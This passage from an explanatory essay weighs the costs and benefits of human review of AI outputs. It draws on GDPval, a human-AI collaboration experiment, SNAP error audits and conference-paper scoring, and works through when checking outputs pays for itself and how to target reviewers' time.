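Outputs differ in how likely they are to be wrong, so the organisation should start with the ones most worth reviewing. Suppose the insurer can sort 1,000 outputs into five groups by risk of error, and everything else is as above.

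| Group of 200 | AI's error rate | Reduction in loss per review | Net value per review | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 20% | $11.20 | $9.30 | $1,860 |
| Second | 8% | $3.88 | $1.98 | $2,256 |
| Third | 4% | $1.44 | −$0.46 | $2,164 |
| Fourth | 2% | $0.22 | −$1.68 | $1,828 |
| Safest | 1% | −$0.39 | −$2.29 | $1,370 |

Reviewing everything has an average net value of $1.37 per output, but the first 400 reviews gain $2,256 and the last 600 lose $886. The insurer should stop when the next review would cost more than it saves, which happens here at an error rate of about 4.75%. This is well above the break-even error rate of 1.6% because the reviewer's time and the delay also cost money.

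If the reviewers don't have enough time to reach that point, the insurer should rank outputs by benefit per minute of review. A ten-minute review that saves $6 is worth $36 an hour, while a two-minute review that saves $4 is worth $120 an hour.

Yi and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare ways of doing a whole job. If a method succeeds with probability s and costs c, and success is worth V, its expected net value is sV − c. A more expensive and more reliable method is worth using when V exceeds

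V* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate).

Suppose an expert's checking and feedback cost an average of $11.50 per job. With Claude Sonnet 4's 11.5-point gain, feedback pays for itself on jobs worth more than $100. If half of that gain came from the second attempt rather than the expert's feedback, the threshold would be $200.

### What review does to a 90-fold speed-up

Review time can offset most of the apparent savings from AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The professionals' work took an average of 404 minutes per task and cost $361. Assessing the AI's work took 109 minutes and cost $86.

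Let H be the time a professional takes, M the time the model takes, R the review time, and w the share of tasks on which the expert preferred the AI's work. The OpenAI team calculated three speed ratios:

- using the AI's work unchecked: H / M;
- trying the model once, reviewing the result and redoing the task by hand if it isn't good enough: H / [M + R + (1 − w)H];
- trying and reviewing until the result is good enough: H / [(M + R)/w].

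For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes and w is 39%. With one try, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so the speed-up falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

| Model and release year | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up, unchecked | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost ratio, unchecked | Cost ratio, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
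| o4-mini (2025) | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 (2025) | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model took longer or cost more than having the professional do everything. Trying the model once saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 27% to 28% here. GPT-4o was far below that threshold, and o4-mini was barely above it.

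The models in the table are now old, but the formula also gives an upper limit on the speed-up from newer ones. Even if the AI always wins and takes no time, reviewing every output for 109 minutes caps the speed-up at 404/109, or 3.7. Any larger gain requires quicker reviews or skipping some of them.

Some of the formula's assumptions are biased against the models. It treats a tie as a failure and assumes the professional redoes failed work from scratch, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. It also leaves out the time organisations spend checking the professionals' own work.

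Other assumptions are too optimistic, namely that the reviewer never accepts a bad result and that repeated tries all have the same chance of success. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Patwardhan and colleagues instead expect later tries to succeed more often, because the professional will improve the instructions after each failure. Both effects probably occur, so the figures for repeated tries are less reliable than those for one try.

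### Letting people decide only the uncertain cases

To skip reviews safely, an organisation needs to know where people do better than the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to work this out without testing every possible rule. It uses a sufficient-statistic approach, meaning that a single curve contains everything the designer needs to know about how people behave.

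In one experiment, people judged whether factual statements were true after seeing x, the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true. If the AI picks the more likely answer, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the share of people who are right when they see x. People should judge the statements for which V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), and the AI should judge the rest.

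The first stage used 1,501 participants and GPT-4o. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed the AI, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much, so the best rule was to give people only the cases in between.

A second experiment tested the rule on new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, and people who decided every case with its help were right 72.3% of the time. Splitting the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy to 74.9%, or 74.7% when people couldn't see the AI's estimates for the cases they decided. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from choosing who decided each case, rather than from people and the AI working on the same case.

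The August 2026 version of the paper uses the same curve to predict what would happen with a newer model.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case with the AI's help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| People decide only the uncertain cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from involving people drops from 2.3 points to about 0.4. People have to decide about 20 cases for each additional right answer with GPT-4o, and about 35 with Sol. Participants averaged 47 seconds per case in the first experiment, so each additional right answer takes about 16 minutes of work with GPT-4o and 27 with Sol. The rule also does not account for wages. People are no better than the AI at the rule's boundaries, so an employer who pays for their time should give them fewer cases than the rule assigns.

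The predictions for Sol assume that people respond to an estimate of 0.6 in the same way whichever model it comes from. But the statements that are difficult for Sol are probably harder for people too, which would make people's contribution even smaller than predicted. The answer key was also wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed Sol errors that the researchers examined.

Models with similar overall accuracy can need different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues tested AI agents that audit patient records, sending some audits to a clinician with the aim of getting at least 76% of all audits right. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better.

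The researchers chose the cheapest review rule on one set of cases and then tested it on others. An organisation should do the same, because when many rules are compared on the same data, one looks best partly by chance, just as the outputs that passed the second check did so partly by chance.

### Reviewing parts of an output

A reviewer can also check only the parts of an output that matter most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. The researchers then replaced some of these scores with human ones and predicted the average overall score each paper's reviewers had given it.

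When GPT-5-mini gave an overall score directly, it was 1.91 points off the reviewers' average. A statistical model fitted to its ten aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.7 without human help. Adding the human judgement of one well-chosen aspect reduced it to below 0.55. With human judgements of two or three aspects, predictions based on the GPT models were about as good as predictions from all ten human judgements. Predictions based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, required four or five.

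The best aspects to ask people about were those that strongly influenced the overall score and for which the AI's scores were poor predictors of the human's opinion. Asking about the aspects where people were likely to disagree most with the AI worked less well, because a large disagreement about an unimportant aspect hardly changes the decision.

The claim that 20–30% of the human information is enough doesn't mean reviewers could save 70–80% of their time. A language model extracted the human judgements from finished reviews by people who had presumably read the whole paper. Someone asked only about originality would still have to read much of it. The study also used the reviewers' own average score as its target, so it measured how well a few of their opinions predict their overall verdict, which may differ from the paper's true quality.

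### Spreading checks when reliability is unknown

All of these methods need data on where the AI goes wrong, which an organisation starting a new task doesn't have. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human checks among many tasks while learning which ones need them. The method is meant to estimate an average for each task, such as customers' mean answer to a survey question, rather than to correct individual outputs, so it would suit the random audits described above.

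For each task q, let A be the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. Let w be the task's importance and c the cost of one check. If these were known, the best number of checks would be proportional to

√(w × A / c).

Suppose two equally important tasks have A values of 0.16 and 0.04 and the same cost per check. The first should get twice as many checks, so 300 checks split 200 to 100. The combined squared error of the two averages is then 0.16/200 + 0.04/100, or 0.0012, which is 10% lower than with 150 checks each.

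A differs from the AI's inaccuracy. An AI that always guesses exactly 10 points too high is inaccurate, but the organisation can find this bias with a few checks and subtract it from every prediction. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes this distinction and predicts A for new survey questions from earlier surveys.

Ye and colleagues instead learn A during the work. Their method sends each new check to the task where it might reduce the error most per dollar, and it uses an optimistic estimate for tasks with few checks so far. In simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%.

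The saving on real data was small because the number of checks depends on the square root of A. Its value varied tenfold across the questions, from 0.024 to 0.239, but the number of checks varied only about threefold, and a moderately uneven split isn't much better than an even one. The benefit was larger in constructed cases where importance and cost also varied, with errors up to 40% lower. An organisation whose tasks are about equally important can probably split its audits evenly.

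### Pointing reviewers to a suspected error

In the SNAP study, Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of choosing what to check before a state pays out benefits. A statistical model can rank households by risk of error, but it doesn't show reviewers where to look. A language model could read the case file and flag a specific problem, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

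The benefit of flagging depends heavily on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of flags are real errors, that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, and that 80% of the real errors reviewed get corrected, so each correction takes 7.8 minutes of review. Without a flag, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. If one in five of those parts contains an error, each correction takes 100 minutes. Reviewing flags kept its advantage under a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this well. AI also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

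SNAP is also an exception to the simple stopping rule. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. For a state that issues $4 billion in benefits, lowering the rate to just below 6% would save $200 million. The value of one more correction therefore depends on how close the state is to the threshold, and a review that looks too expensive by itself may be worthwhile as part of a larger effort to get below 6%.

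### Rare and expensive errors

Review can be very valuable without improving the pass rate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. A reviewer fixes ten of the 50, including the only two with severe errors, but introduces minor errors into ten correct outputs. The pass rate is still 95%, but no severe errors remain.

| | AI alone | Reviewed output |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, $10 each | 48 | 50 |
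| Severe errors, $25,000 each | 2 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| Median loss per output | $0 | $0 |
| Total loss | $50,480 | $500 |

A severe error lowers the pass rate by the same amount as a minor one, and neither affects the median because most outputs have no error. When errors are weighted by the loss they cause, review saves about $50 per output.

Real AI output contains errors of this kind. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work in GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, counting ties as losses, about 1.8% of its outputs were catastrophic. At $20,000 each, these errors would cost $366 per output, more than the $361 cost of the professional's work. An $86 review would pay for itself by catching about a quarter of them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their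 savings figures leave out the cost of catastrophic errors.

Rare errors are hard to measure. If 0.2% of outputs contain a severe error, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about one time in seven, and review will then look like a waste of money. But finding none in such a sample is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which at $25,000 per error would mean an expected loss of $75 per output.

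A better way to estimate what review saves by preventing severe errors is to multiply their frequency, their cost and the share that reviewers repair. The frequency can come from long-run records and random audits, the cost from past claims, and the repair rate from tests with planted severe errors. If 0.2% of outputs contain a severe error, each error costs $25,000, and reviewers repair half of them, review saves an average of $25 per output. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on whether a severe error happened to turn up during a short trial.

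The size of the possible loss also affects which outputs to review first. A 1% chance of a $25,000 error is an expected loss of $250, while a 30% chance of a $10 error is an expected loss of $3. An organisation that ranks outputs only by the AI's confidence would review the output with the possible $10 error first. The SNAP risk model has a mild form of this problem, because it ranks households by the probability of an error above $56, although the state's penalty depends on how many dollars were paid wrongly.

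Averages may still be the wrong target for an organisation that one disaster could ruin. Chatrath and colleagues' framework therefore allows a separate limit on the worst losses, such as the average loss among the worst 1% of outputs. In the example above, review cuts that average from $5,008 to $10.

### Accountability and legal duties

Even a well-chosen loss omits some reasons for human review. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. Some laws require human oversight regardless of the figures. Review may also help people develop judgement. People Managing People argues that companies cutting mid-level jobs to pay for AI are losing the people who would later have enough experience to overrule it.

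An organisation can treat a legal duty as a constraint and look for the best form of review that satisfies it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, requiring a person to decide every case lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%. A society might reasonably accept that loss to keep people in charge. When people decided every case, showing them the AI's estimates still raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

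Most of the benefits cited in the argument from accountability also depend on reviewers catching errors. If a doctor approves every prescription the AI suggests, the patient has someone to blame but is no safer. The doctor also becomes responsible for mistakes they had little chance of noticing. A junior employee who approves everything probably doesn't learn much.

This reply answers only part of the argument, because an explanation or compensation is valuable to someone who has been harmed even if the reviewer missed the error. But an organisation can often provide both by making a named manager responsible for the AI system, without paying someone to read every output. Where the law allows either approach, the case for reading every output still depends on how many errors the readers catch and how much those errors would have cost.
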